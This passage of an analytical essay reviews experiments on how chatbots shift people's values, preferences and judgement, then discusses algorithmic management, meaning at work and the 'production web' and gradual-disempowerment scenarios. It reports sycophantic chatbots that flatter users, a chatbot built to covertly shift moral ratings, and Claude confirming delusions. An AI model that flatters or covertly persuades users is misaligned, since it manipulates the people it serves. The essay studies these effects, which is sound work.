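So far the case for premise 2, that AI systems change what people want, has relied on invented examples, mathematical models and simulated users. Experiments with real people are recent, and the longest one described below ran for four weeks. Most assign people to groups at random, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. Researchers often measure such a difference with Cohen's d or a similar statistic, which divides the gap between the group averages by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

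### Value priorities after a short conversation

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on real dilemmas that set someone's own interests against other people's. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. Everyone completed three rounds, each with a new dilemma, a piece of written advice and 19 questions about what mattered to them. AI was involved only in the second round, when 150 people talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and named no values in the instructions.

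The main outcome was a personal-focus score, the weight people give to their own success and independence minus the weight they give to other people and social order. Participants answered on a six-point scale. After the conversations, the score rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than it did in the reading group (d = 0.37 to 0.51), with similar results for all three chatbots. Most of the change came from people giving more weight to personal success. Their concern for others barely fell in absolute terms. Participants' ratings of the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted.

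The third round took about six minutes and involved no AI. By the end, the gap between the groups had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. About a third of this narrowing came from a rise in the reading group's score. The people who had chatted had therefore not fully returned to their starting scores, but they were no further from them than the people who had only read.

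The main weakness is that the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time could explain some of the shift. The participants were also advising strangers and might respond differently to their own dilemmas.

This is good evidence for the side-effect route in premise 2, because nobody had asked the chatbots to influence people. If a value is a lasting standard, it is weaker evidence that AI changes values, because the difference vanished within minutes. But even a brief shift could matter at work. If Mara consulted a chatbot before every job, she might make each decision while the shift lasted, even though her values returned to what they were by evening.

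### Moral judgements two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight scenes on a nine-point scale. One scene showed a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the scenes with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, arguing for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. For the other four scenes, a second chatbot discussed topics unrelated to morality. Forty-seven people rated the scenes again 14 to 16 days later.

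Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and was 6.81 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though that comparison included only 26 people. Ratings of the other scenes hardly changed. The reported effect sizes range from about 0.7 to more than 2. According to the abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change during that period was not statistically significant. The chatbot had little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

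The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which complicates the result because extreme ratings tend to move that way on their own. Someone who judges a scene unusually harshly one day will, on average, judge it more mildly the next time. The average for the comparison scenes could hide this drift, because harsh ratings would fall while mild ones rose. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. A larger trial could test this directly by having the chatbot push some harsh ratings even higher.

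Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants did not notice the persuasion. This is weak support for premise 3, because people can notice an attempt to persuade them and not mind. If the chatbot's arguments were good, it may not have bypassed participants' reflection.

### Why one change faded and the other lasted

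Persuasion may have more lasting effects than neutral conversation, which may only make some considerations more prominent for a while, because an argument gives people something to remember. Rahman and colleagues explain their result in roughly this way. They distinguish the values active during a particular judgement from a person's broader priorities, which usually change over years.

But the two experiments also measured different things. The participants in Hong Kong rated the same scenes three times, so they could remember what they had concluded about the manager. The Americans met a new dilemma and new questions in each round, so remembering their conclusion about the previous one would have helped them little. These designs cannot separate the explanations, but researchers could do so by having a chatbot argue for ambition and then tracking people's general priorities for two weeks,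 or by having a neutral chatbot discuss the manager and then asking for the same ratings again.

The lasting change is also narrower than a change in "moral values". Someone who has become more lenient towards one manager may value fairness as much as before.

### Choosing AI over people

Other experiments study a preference rather than a value: whether people would rather confide in an AI system or a person. In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The main analysis covers 944 people. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose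 AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger.

In an experiment where people talked to either a chatbot or a stranger, most participants wanted AI to begin with. In the chatbot group, 68% had asked for a chatbot, and that share changed by only about two points. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share who wanted AI fell from 62% to 46%. The researchers conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again, but most of the difference between the groups seems to come from people who discovered that they liked talking to a stranger.

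Some of this was probably learning. People who had wanted a human listener but got a chatbot came to find it as emotionally supportive as people who chose a chatbot had expected it to be. They also came to see it as less judgemental. A preference that changes because someone tries an option and finds it better than expected is a poor example for premise 3. It resembles Holt's wish for a second child, which came from attending closely to the first.

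The researchers also ran a longer, 28-day trial with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose AI for discussing personal matters and, separately, whether they would choose a person.

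| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The rise in choosing AI was clearly larger in the first two groups than in the non-personal group, even after the researchers adjusted for the groups' different starting points. Only the personal group had a clearly larger fall in choosing a person than the non-personal group. Over the whole sample, both changes were small (d = 0.12), and large majorities said they would still choose a person. The trial had no group without AI, and the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The trial also recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

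These results support premise 2 but also limit it. A month of practical conversation with AI had almost no effect on whom people wanted to confide in, so translating with AI all day might not make Mara turn to it for comfort. Working this way could still change how she wants to translate, but this comparison did not measure that.

### How flattery affects people's view of their friends

A sycophantic chatbot readily agrees with its users and affirms their views. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

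People usually prefer advice from friends and family to advice from AI. That gap was 0.37 points narrower on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one (d = 0.19). The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 points against 5.70, d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with other people. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them, or on their readiness to accept that they might be wrong.

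The drop in satisfaction may be the closest any of these trials comes to showing a change in people's standards, since the participants' friends had presumably not become worse company. In the researchers' statistical analysis, much of the drop was associated with a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by other people. If that explanation is right, the participants had begun to judge their friends against a chatbot that required much less effort.

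The evidence for this is still modest. The effects are small, the satisfaction measure was exploratory, and the researchers picked topics on which uncritical support could do harm. The main comparison was with a neutral chatbot, so it shows the effect of flattery but not how using AI compares with using none.

A separate experiment in the same paper bears on the incentive route in premise 2. Five hundred people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Choosing versions by popularity could therefore favour the sycophantic chatbot, which makes users' friends seem less satisfying.

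Flattery requires little knowledge of the person, but the messages in version C depend on it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation in a trial where 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a detailed survey about the user, and a third had no personal information. Participants' views of how competent, useful and close to them the AI was changed mainly with repeated use and less with personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and received advice. Since every group used a chatbot, some of the changes over the week could come from answering similar questions every day.

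Akbulut and colleagues also describe an experiment on political persuasion in which personalising the arguments had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. This is mildly reassuring about version C, but neither experiment gave a system months to learn which messages raise a particular person's output.

### Judgement handed over

People may also keep their values and stop using them, because they let a chatbot decide. In their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues could not observe users' real values or what they did afterwards. The signs of distortion they looked for therefore indicate what they call disempowerment potential, not confirmed harm. An AI model graded each conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published these approximate rates for one week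 in December 2025:

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

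The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These figures are rough. When the researchers checked the grading against human ratings, more than 95% of grades fell within one level of the human one, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

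The above-baseline approval of flagged conversations mentioned earlier held for all three kinds of potential. When a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened, approval fell below the baseline for value judgements and actions. This was partly because the signs often included regret, as when users complained that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". But approval stayed above the baseline when people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings are therefore least useful as a warning when users do not know that anything has gone wrong, which is the situation premise 3 describes.

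Still, most of these users had asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or what to text back, and Claude told them. Their cases are closer to Mara's request in version D than to the secret messages in version C.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would reward such answers. They used a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers use these models to score answers during training. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting the answers that the model scored highest did not reduce disempowering answers, but it did not make them much more common either. Training may therefore reward them less than the thumbs-up figures suggest.

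The method would probably miss version B, because Mara might ask her system to tidy a draft a thousand times in a year without any single request looking as if she had given up her own judgement. The low rates in technical conversations are therefore only weak evidence that AI does not change people's standards at work.

### People who say AI has given them more control

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The researchers, several of them from Google, collected diaries, interviewed participants and observed them at home and at work. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives, the opposite of disempowerment. Charmaine, who used AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings, credited it with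 better pay and more respect from male colleagues. Valerie spent the time it saved her on two-hour lunches with people from work.

These accounts show that people can turn higher output into things they value. One participant, Rhonda, said AI was bringing out "a version of me that I need to be", which suggests she would endorse the change under Frankfurt's test. But the sample did not include people who had tried chatbots and given up, and there was no comparison group. The researchers caution that people who feel more capable may not have more power or keep their abilities in the long run.

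Beacock and colleagues found that people with unpredictable lives or little support reported the largest gains in agency. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations where users seemed vulnerable. Both findings could be true of the same people. Angela, an American participant who juggled several jobs and felt estranged from her family, treated a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser. Someone in her position has much to gain from a chatbot that is always available, but has few people who might tell her when it is wrong. She can tell an interviewer how much better she feels, but an interview cannot easily establish whether her judgements are still her own.

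### Skills without the tool

Some of the same users worried about losing abilities. Travis, who was relieved to have AI help with data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements*, a paper calling for longer studies, that relying too much on AI could erode mental skills. They cite earlier research on how satellite navigation can weaken people's ability to find their own way. This evidence makes the risk plausible but does not show how large it is for translators or others who write with AI.

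The trials above were not designed to test skill, so they offer little evidence about it. The closest is the third round of the value-priorities experiment, in which people wrote advice without AI a few minutes after using it. Their advice had tended to cover a narrower range of ideas during the AI round, most clearly with ChatGPT, but it returned to its earlier range in the third round. This result measures style after one short conversation and does not show whether the advice was good. The persistent errors in the medical-image experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite are more worrying, but they come from a single unaided task.

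Losing a skill does not necessarily make a person less autonomous. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They make an exception for skills a person needs to see the world accurately or to recognise and act on her values. Mara's ear for rhythm may be such a skill. If she could no longer hear that a sentence was clumsy, she would have lost part of what she needs to decide whether clumsiness matters.

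A useful trial would have some translators work with AI for several months and others without it. All of them would then translate unaided, and judges would score the results without knowing who had used AI. The trial should also pay the translators for quality in some of the tests. If the AI group translated badly only when they weren't paid for quality, they would have kept the skill but lost interest in using it, which is closer to version B.

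### No trial of a system built for output

None of the trials described here randomly assigned people to an AI system trained or selected to raise output. Participants discussed dilemmas, feelings and moral scenes, and none of the trials took place under workplace quotas. The results show that AI can affect people's judgements and preferences, sometimes unintentionally, but they do not establish whether the systems in premise 1 have the effects in premise 2.

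To test that link, an agency could give some translators an AI tool chosen for speed, give others one chosen for quality, and have a third group work to the same quotas without AI. The third group would be essential because quotas alone might gradually lower the translators' standards. To test premise 3, the researchers would also need to ask the translators whether they had noticed any change and what they thought of it.

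There is even less evidence on premise 5. The emotional-support and sycophancy trials took their final measurements at the end of the period of use, so they do not show whether people's preferences went back to what they had been after they stopped using the AI. Only the Hong Kong experiment measured again weeks later, and it tested a chatbot built to persuade.

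## Freedom and meaning in work managed for output

Suppose a long trial found that systems built for output don't change people's values. Mara would then be in version A, working faster and still caring about careful sentences. But she could be less free because of how the agency uses the system to manage her, and her work could mean less to her even though she wants the same things as before.

### What the software decides

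Under algorithmic management, software takes over some or all of a manager's tasks. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, describe software that allocates tasks, sets shifts, assesses performance, influences pay and recommends disciplinary measures. Software can also make people work faster without ordering them to. If Mara's system sends her the next job the moment she finishes one and counts her pages at the end of the day, she will probably speed up.

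Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the European Union, in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports OECD figures showing that 67% of American firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe, and attributes the gap to the law.

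How much a system decides also depends on its place in the work. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers. Radiologists used AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. Bankers had to tell customers when software had refused their loans. In a third group, which included restaurant-style crew members and a supply chain analyst, software directed the work or made recommendations that everyone expected staff to follow. Mara is in much the same position as this third group, even if her manager could in theory overrule the system.

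### Three senses of freedom

On the simplest view, Mara is free as long as nobody interferes with her choices by blocking or penalising them. A system interferes if it locks her out of the slow queue, but not if it only suggests the fast one.

The republican tradition in political philosophy sets a stricter standard, on which a person is free only if nobody dominates her by holding unchecked power over her. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave still lives at his mercy. If Mara's agency lets her refuse rush jobs but could start punishing refusals tomorrow, then on this view it dominates her even though it does not interfere.

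A third sense of freedom, from the German philosopher Hegel, requires that people understand the institutions they act within and can take a considered attitude towards them. A strong union might stop the agency from abusing its power over Mara, yet she might have no idea what her score is for or what becomes of her translations. She would then lack this kind of freedom even though nobody dominated her.

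### Is an algorithm less arbitrary than a human boss?

*Radical labour republicanism* (2025) belongs to a school of thought that applies non-domination to work and calls for institutions that give workers a voice. Applied to algorithmic management, the argument is roughly that an employer has power over workers who can't easily leave, because it controls their tasks, pay and jobs. Software adds to that power by letting the employer watch more of what workers do and reward or punish it more easily. Workers therefore become more dominated unless the checks on that power grow too.

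A defender of the software can reply that human bosses have moods and favourites. A formula that counts accepted pages is the same for every translator, and Mara can work out her result in advance. If domination means subjection to arbitrary power, replacing a capricious manager with a fixed rule seems to increase freedom.

*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) disputes the claim that algorithms are predictable. The paper argues that a choice is free only if the person can reasonably foresee its consequences, an argument that doesn't rely on non-domination. Someone who orders the healthiest dish on a menu and always gets a random one cannot use her choices to eat well. Complex algorithms put workers in a similar position, the paper argues, and making the algorithms better at coping with a changing world makes their outputs harder to predict. Workers also lose the social knowledge that helps them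 anticipate a human boss. Mara might know that her manager is impatient on Mondays and forgives lateness if she phones ahead, but she can't get to know a ranking model this way.

This is a good objection to systems that keep learning, such as those that allocate rides to drivers. It is weaker against simple software, such as the many management tools that contain no AI, since Mara could predict a page count perfectly.

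But a predictable power can still be arbitrary in the republican sense. A master who whips his slave at exactly nine every morning is easy to predict and still dominates him completely. For republicans, power is arbitrary unless the people under it can contest it and hold somebody to account. By that standard, the agency dominates Mara if it can rewrite the formula whenever it likes, though the formula itself doesn't. She would be freer under a published rule that the agency couldn't change without the translators' agreement than under a kind manager who could decide as they pleased. The software doesn't bring about such an arrangement, but it makes one possible because people can inspect and negotiate a written rule more easily than a manager's instincts.

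Algorithmic management can make it harder to hold anyone to account. Lee and colleagues found workers who were accountable for decisions that the software had made. Managers in the OECD's survey for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* also complained that accountability was unclear and that they couldn't easily follow the tools' logic. If Mara's manager can't explain why her ranking fell, she has little reason to appeal to him. Lee and colleagues add that workers directed by software need to be able to challenge patterns in its decisions over time. For example, six months of late-evening jobs might show that the system penalises translators with children, which a single late job couldn't show.

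Consultation is a weak check. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, notes that 63% of firms said they consulted workers about such tools, but mostly consulted managers. An employer can also hear workers' objections and go ahead anyway. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore want collective bargaining over how firms introduce and design these systems. They point out that privacy law is not enough, because a firm can handle Mara's data lawfully and still set her an unreasonable target.

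### Why explanations might matter in themselves

In *Freedom at Work*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh develops the Hegelian idea of freedom. She imagines an unjust society in which a trustworthy oracle promises justice within five years. Five years later, an algorithm allocates benefits and burdens, and the society is perfectly just, but the system is so complex that only the oracle understands why. Vredenburgh expects many readers to feel that something is still wrong. The usual reasons for wanting explanations, such as being able to appeal against an unfair decision, can't account for this feeling, because no decision is unfair.

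Vredenburgh's own explanation has four steps:

1. People can't help taking some attitude towards the institutions that shape their lives, from wholehearted support to rejection. Vredenburgh calls this a practical orientation.
2. Such an attitude is fitting only if it matches what the institution is really like, and it is the person's own only if it rests on reasons she can grasp.
3. To grasp those reasons is to grasp an explanation of how the institution works and why that makes it good or bad. The explanation is therefore part of having a proper attitude and not merely a means to one.
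4. Work takes up so much of life that people need this kind of explanation of their workplaces.

People who systematically can't get such explanations are alienated, even if their workplace happens to be good. Vredenburgh compares this to discovering that a friend is only pretending to be one. It is better to know and adjust one's attitude than to stay pleasantly deceived. Explanations also help people do their jobs well, because no job description covers every case. If Mara knows that nervous patients will read a hospital leaflet, she can decide how to phrase a warning that her instructions don't mention.

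Vredenburgh thinks the threat from machine-learning models being too complicated to understand is overrated, because people can often judge a system from its purpose and its general rules. When the American state of Indiana automated its welfare system, it denied more than a million applications in three years, twice as many as before. The system treated any mistake in the paperwork as a "failure to cooperate". Knowing that rule helps people understand what the system was doing to poor residents, even if they never read the code.

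Isolation is a more serious obstacle. Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad, earns money by checking whether two photographs show the same Uber driver, for instance after he has shaved off his beard. Other workers label images without knowing what the finished database will be used for. Platforms that divide work this finely usually give workers no built-in way to talk to one another, though many workers find their own ways to share advice.

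The other serious obstacle is loss of control. Uber has hidden destinations and fares until drivers accepted a ride, sent misleading messages about high demand and awarded meaningless badges. A driver can at least ask a manager the reason for an order, but he has no one to ask about an automated nudge, and a manipulative one may keep him from thinking to ask. A measure can also replace the purpose it was meant to serve, as in value capture. Vredenburgh distinguishes two experiences of alienation that may follow. Some people work like automatons, without asking what the work is for, while others feel divided because what they are rewarded for conflicts with what they believe the job is. Mara may be in the first group in version B. In version A she could easily be in the second, since she still cares about rhythm but is scored on something else all day.

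Anyone who sees nothing wrong with the perfectly just society can reject the whole argument, and those who do feel uneasy may be worrying, despite Vredenburgh's stipulations, that a system nobody understands could go wrong later. Vredenburgh accepts that human firms are also hard to understand, and argues only that AI makes the problem worse. The argument also doesn't make explanation a remedy for bad work, since knowing why a job is pointless doesn't make it worth doing. But Mara's translation agency would have to do fairly little to meet the argument's demands. A page explaining what the score is for, who set it and where her translations go would provide much of what she needs, and nobody would have to examine the model's inner workings.

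### Which tasks AI might take

People can understand their work well and still find that AI has taken the part they liked. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well on questions about meaning, covering 171 tasks in 22 occupations. They then extended the results to 10,131 tasks using language models, whose ratings showed moderate to strong agreement with the workers' ratings. Tasks that AI could plausibly do or speed up scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while tasks less exposed to AI involved more emotional awareness, personal contact and relationships.

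This suggests that AI threatens more than dull, routine work, but exposure is a rough measure. The researchers counted a task as exposed if it ranked in the top quarter of an index that matches AI patents to tasks. A high rank doesn't show that any employer has automated the task, or that workers enjoy it less when AI helps. The study also covered mostly computer-based work.

The same workers had a stronger wish for AI to take over tasks they found pointless. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) analysed 620 of their ratings, using five statements such as "The task feels pointless". One nurse found interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful and recording vital signs less so. For each standard deviation increase in a task's pointlessness score, the wish to have AI do it completely rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and the amount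 of human involvement workers thought it would need fell by 0.22 points.

The two results are compatible because one concerns what AI can do and the other what workers want it to do. If employers automate whatever the technology makes easy, they may take tasks that workers would rather keep. Workers' ratings aren't a complete guide either, since a task can feel pointless and still matter. For example, reviewing legal documents scored high for pointlessness, but most clients would still want their lawyer to do it.

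Occupational data are consistent with Ranjit and colleagues' results. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares job satisfaction and meaning with automation estimates from 2013 and 2023. Under the 2013 estimates, the most automatable jobs were less satisfying and meaningful. That relationship weakens or even reverses under the 2023 estimates, because AI can now do some of the work of teachers, therapists and senior executives.

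How much a worker stands to lose depends on what she wants from work. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, finds that the link between work and meaning is less clear than people often suppose and varies widely between workers. *What is Work For?* (2026) sorts workers by their main motivation, which may be pay, the work itself, community or status, and finds these types spread evenly across occupations and incomes. So an agency couldn't assume that its translators care about craft and its cleaners only about money.

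### How an unused machine can take meaning away

AI might reduce the meaning of Mara's work without doing any of it. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. Once a machine can do the task, the product is still as useful, but it no longer depends on the worker in the same way.

This can make a harmful invention profitable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Mara will take the job only if her pay and the meaning she finds in it are together worth at least 100 a day to her. Being useful is worth 10 to her and making a difference is worth 20, so the agency can hire her for 70. Her translations are worth 110 a day to the agency.

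| Per day | Before the machine exists | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the job to Mara | 30 | 10 |
| Pay she requires | 70 | 90 |
| Agency's gain from employing her | 40 | 20 |
| Agency's gain from the machine, before any licence fee | – | 25 |

A machine worth 25 could not have competed with the original job, which was worth 40 to the agency. But the machine's existence removes meaning that was worth 20 to Mara, so she now costs 20 more to employ and the agency gains only 20 by employing her. The developer can charge up to 5 a day for the machine, and the agency will switch. The invention is profitable if development costs less than that. Yet the total gain has fallen from 40 to 25, even before subtracting the cost of development. Mara ends up no worse off only because she can find something else worth 100 to her.

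If the machine were worth only 10, the agency would keep Mara and nobody would use it. She would still cost 20 more a day than before, and the developer would owe the agency nothing for the loss.

Pay may not adjust so smoothly. Suppose Mara's old contract paid her 85, which was 15 more than she needed to stay. When the machine appears, she would absorb 15 of the loss before leaving, so the agency needs to raise her pay by only 5 to keep her. Gans concludes that existing workers bear the loss up to the amount by which their job was better than their alternatives.

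The model also implies that developers have a reason to target meaningful work. People accept lower pay for work they find meaningful, and that lower pay normally protects the work from automation. An invention that destroys the meaning removes this protection, and the developer earns more. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Gans adds that a developer may profit by demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, because the publicity makes human work less attractive even if it doesn't improve the machine.

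All of this depends on people losing meaning when they learn that a machine could replace them. Some surely do, but many people bake bread that they could easily buy. Mara might also think that the machine's drafts have poor rhythm, in which case her own contribution would matter as much as ever. If she does lose meaning, it will be because she still wants to make a difference and the machine has made that harder, not because anyone changed her preferences.

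### When automation would free people

The case for automation is that much work is tedious, and people could do something better with the time. Scripter describes a common reply to worries about lost work, that people can find the benefits of work elsewhere, often in better activities. Someone who translates washing machine manuals because she likes being around her colleagues might enjoy a choir more. *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’* accepts this reply for every benefit of work except the chance to contribute to society.

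This case would hold for Mara only if the system took the tasks she is glad to lose. She could spend longer on sentences if it handled invoices and terminology checks, but if it drafted everything and left her to correct the errors, she would lose the part of the work she loved. Ghia and colleagues' results suggest that workers could often tell their employers which tasks to automate, but an employer who cares only about output has little reason to ask them.

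The worker would also have to get some of the time AI saves. Aloisi and De Stefano warn that employers may instead raise targets because AI supposedly makes staff faster, even when staff spend hours checking its mistakes. But they also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting with workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to show how common this would be, but the results suggest that employers needn't always choose between higher output and better work.

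If the agency no longer needed Mara at all, she would need an income and another way to be useful. *What is Work For?* points out that money alone might not be enough for people who value their work for more than its pay. She could care for relatives or translate for a refugee charity, and either might matter more than her old job. But if machines could do those things well too, she could again lose her way of being useful.

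## Competition for output and value lock-in

An agency that wanted to protect the part of the work Mara loves would still have to compete for clients. Suppose it keeps a slow queue for careful prose and a rival does not. The rival delivers sooner and charges less, and many clients can't tell the difference. The agency can close the slow queue, lose work or look for clients who will pay for careful prose. Its managers have only these choices, even though they may love a good sentence as much as Mara does. If every agency faces the same pressure, systems built for output could spread across the industry, as premise 1 claims, and their effects on people's values could become hard to undo, as premise 5 claims.

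### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, takes this pressure to its extreme. Critch tells a story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that comes to run without people:

1. Technology firms sell software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost their whole job.
2. Companies that don't use the software fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
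3. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, so they no longer need suppliers outside the web.
4. They replace most of their workers, on generous retirement terms. Each company in effect maximises production in its industry, and people enjoy a flood of cheap goods.
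5. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. It is hard to prove harm in court, because competition law looks mainly at whether consumers are well off.
6. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.
7. The companies use up farmland, water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

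Critch then changes the details, but humanity dies out in every variant. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow faster, so the strict countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue when somebody disrupts part of it, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and different people may lead at different times. In the production web, competition keeps the process going by eliminating slow producers, whatever makes them slow.

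If one agency keeps its slow queue, its clients can go elsewhere, and the industry changes anyway. Critch therefore argues that giving each AI system good goals isn't enough, and that people also need to reduce the pressure to compete on production and find ways for companies to cooperate more. For translators, that might mean an industry-wide agreement on a minimum time per page.

The extinction at the end is the most speculative part of the story. The argument about preferences depends only on the early part, in which companies that automate displace companies that don't.

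### How fast other values lose ground

One reply in the comments under Critch's post is that people and firms who also care about other things lose ground very slowly. Suppose everyone earns the same return, so that wealth grows in proportion to the share of income people save. The average saver puts away 99%, while one person saves 95% and spends the rest on what she values. If the whole economy grows by a factor of G and her saving rate is s, she keeps this fraction of her original share:

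G^(s/0.99 − 1)

With 10,000-fold growth and a saving rate of 95%, she would keep about 0.69 of her original share. The reply's estimate that she would lose about half therefore made its case look weaker than it was. Her share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28-million-fold.

| Her saving rate (average: 99%) | Growth in her wealth | Fraction of her original share she keeps |
|---|---|---|
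| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | about 10-fold | 0.1% |

The lower rows show how much depends on the saving rate. The world currently saves roughly 25% of its income, and people who kept saving at that rate would become ten times richer but lose nearly all their economic influence. After so much growth, however, they could live very well on a small fraction of their income, so they could afford to save more. According to the reply, taxes also usually transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

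The calculation also assumes that caring about other things doesn't reduce the return on savings. Critch doubts this. In his account, boards at first meet their automated chief executives regularly to check that the company is still doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the boards give them up one by one, each wishing the others would stop. If a company that kept the meetings grew half as fast as its rivals, it would retain only 1% of its original share after 10,000-fold growth.

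How much a value weakens a firm's competitive position depends on whether people can pursue it outside production. Mara's translation agency could fund a staff choir out of its profits and lose little ground to competitors. Careful prose costs more because it takes up working time. Owners who loved careful prose could still fund a slow queue with the profits from the fast one, but most of the agency's work would then go through the fast queue, and most of its translators would work there.

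Others in the discussion thought that governments would step in, because honest AI advisers would warn political leaders of a coming catastrophe and a handful of powerful states could force companies to slow down. This is plausible when the threat is extinction, but governments are unlikely to declare an emergency over a change in the rhythm of sentences, and fewer people would ask them to once they no longer cared about the change.

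### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* generalises the worry from companies to economies, cultures and states. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The paper argues that people also have a less visible influence, because none of these systems can run without them. Firms need workers, who then have money to spend as consumers. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given governments a reason to educate people and extend their rights. If AI could do the work instead, people would lose this influence, and their deliberate efforts would also carry less weight, since a strike achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers.

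The economic change could begin before AI is good enough to take over the work. Once firms expect to automate a task, they have less reason to train people in it, which makes automation more likely. Mara's agency might stop teaching new translators about style years before any system could judge style as well as she does.

A fall in workers' share of income would be one sign of this change, though an ambiguous one. US employee compensation fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The annual series in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025) starts at 49.5% in 1929 and rises to 50.9% in 1930. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that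 economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income. The 2026 figure therefore doesn't show that AI is the cause.

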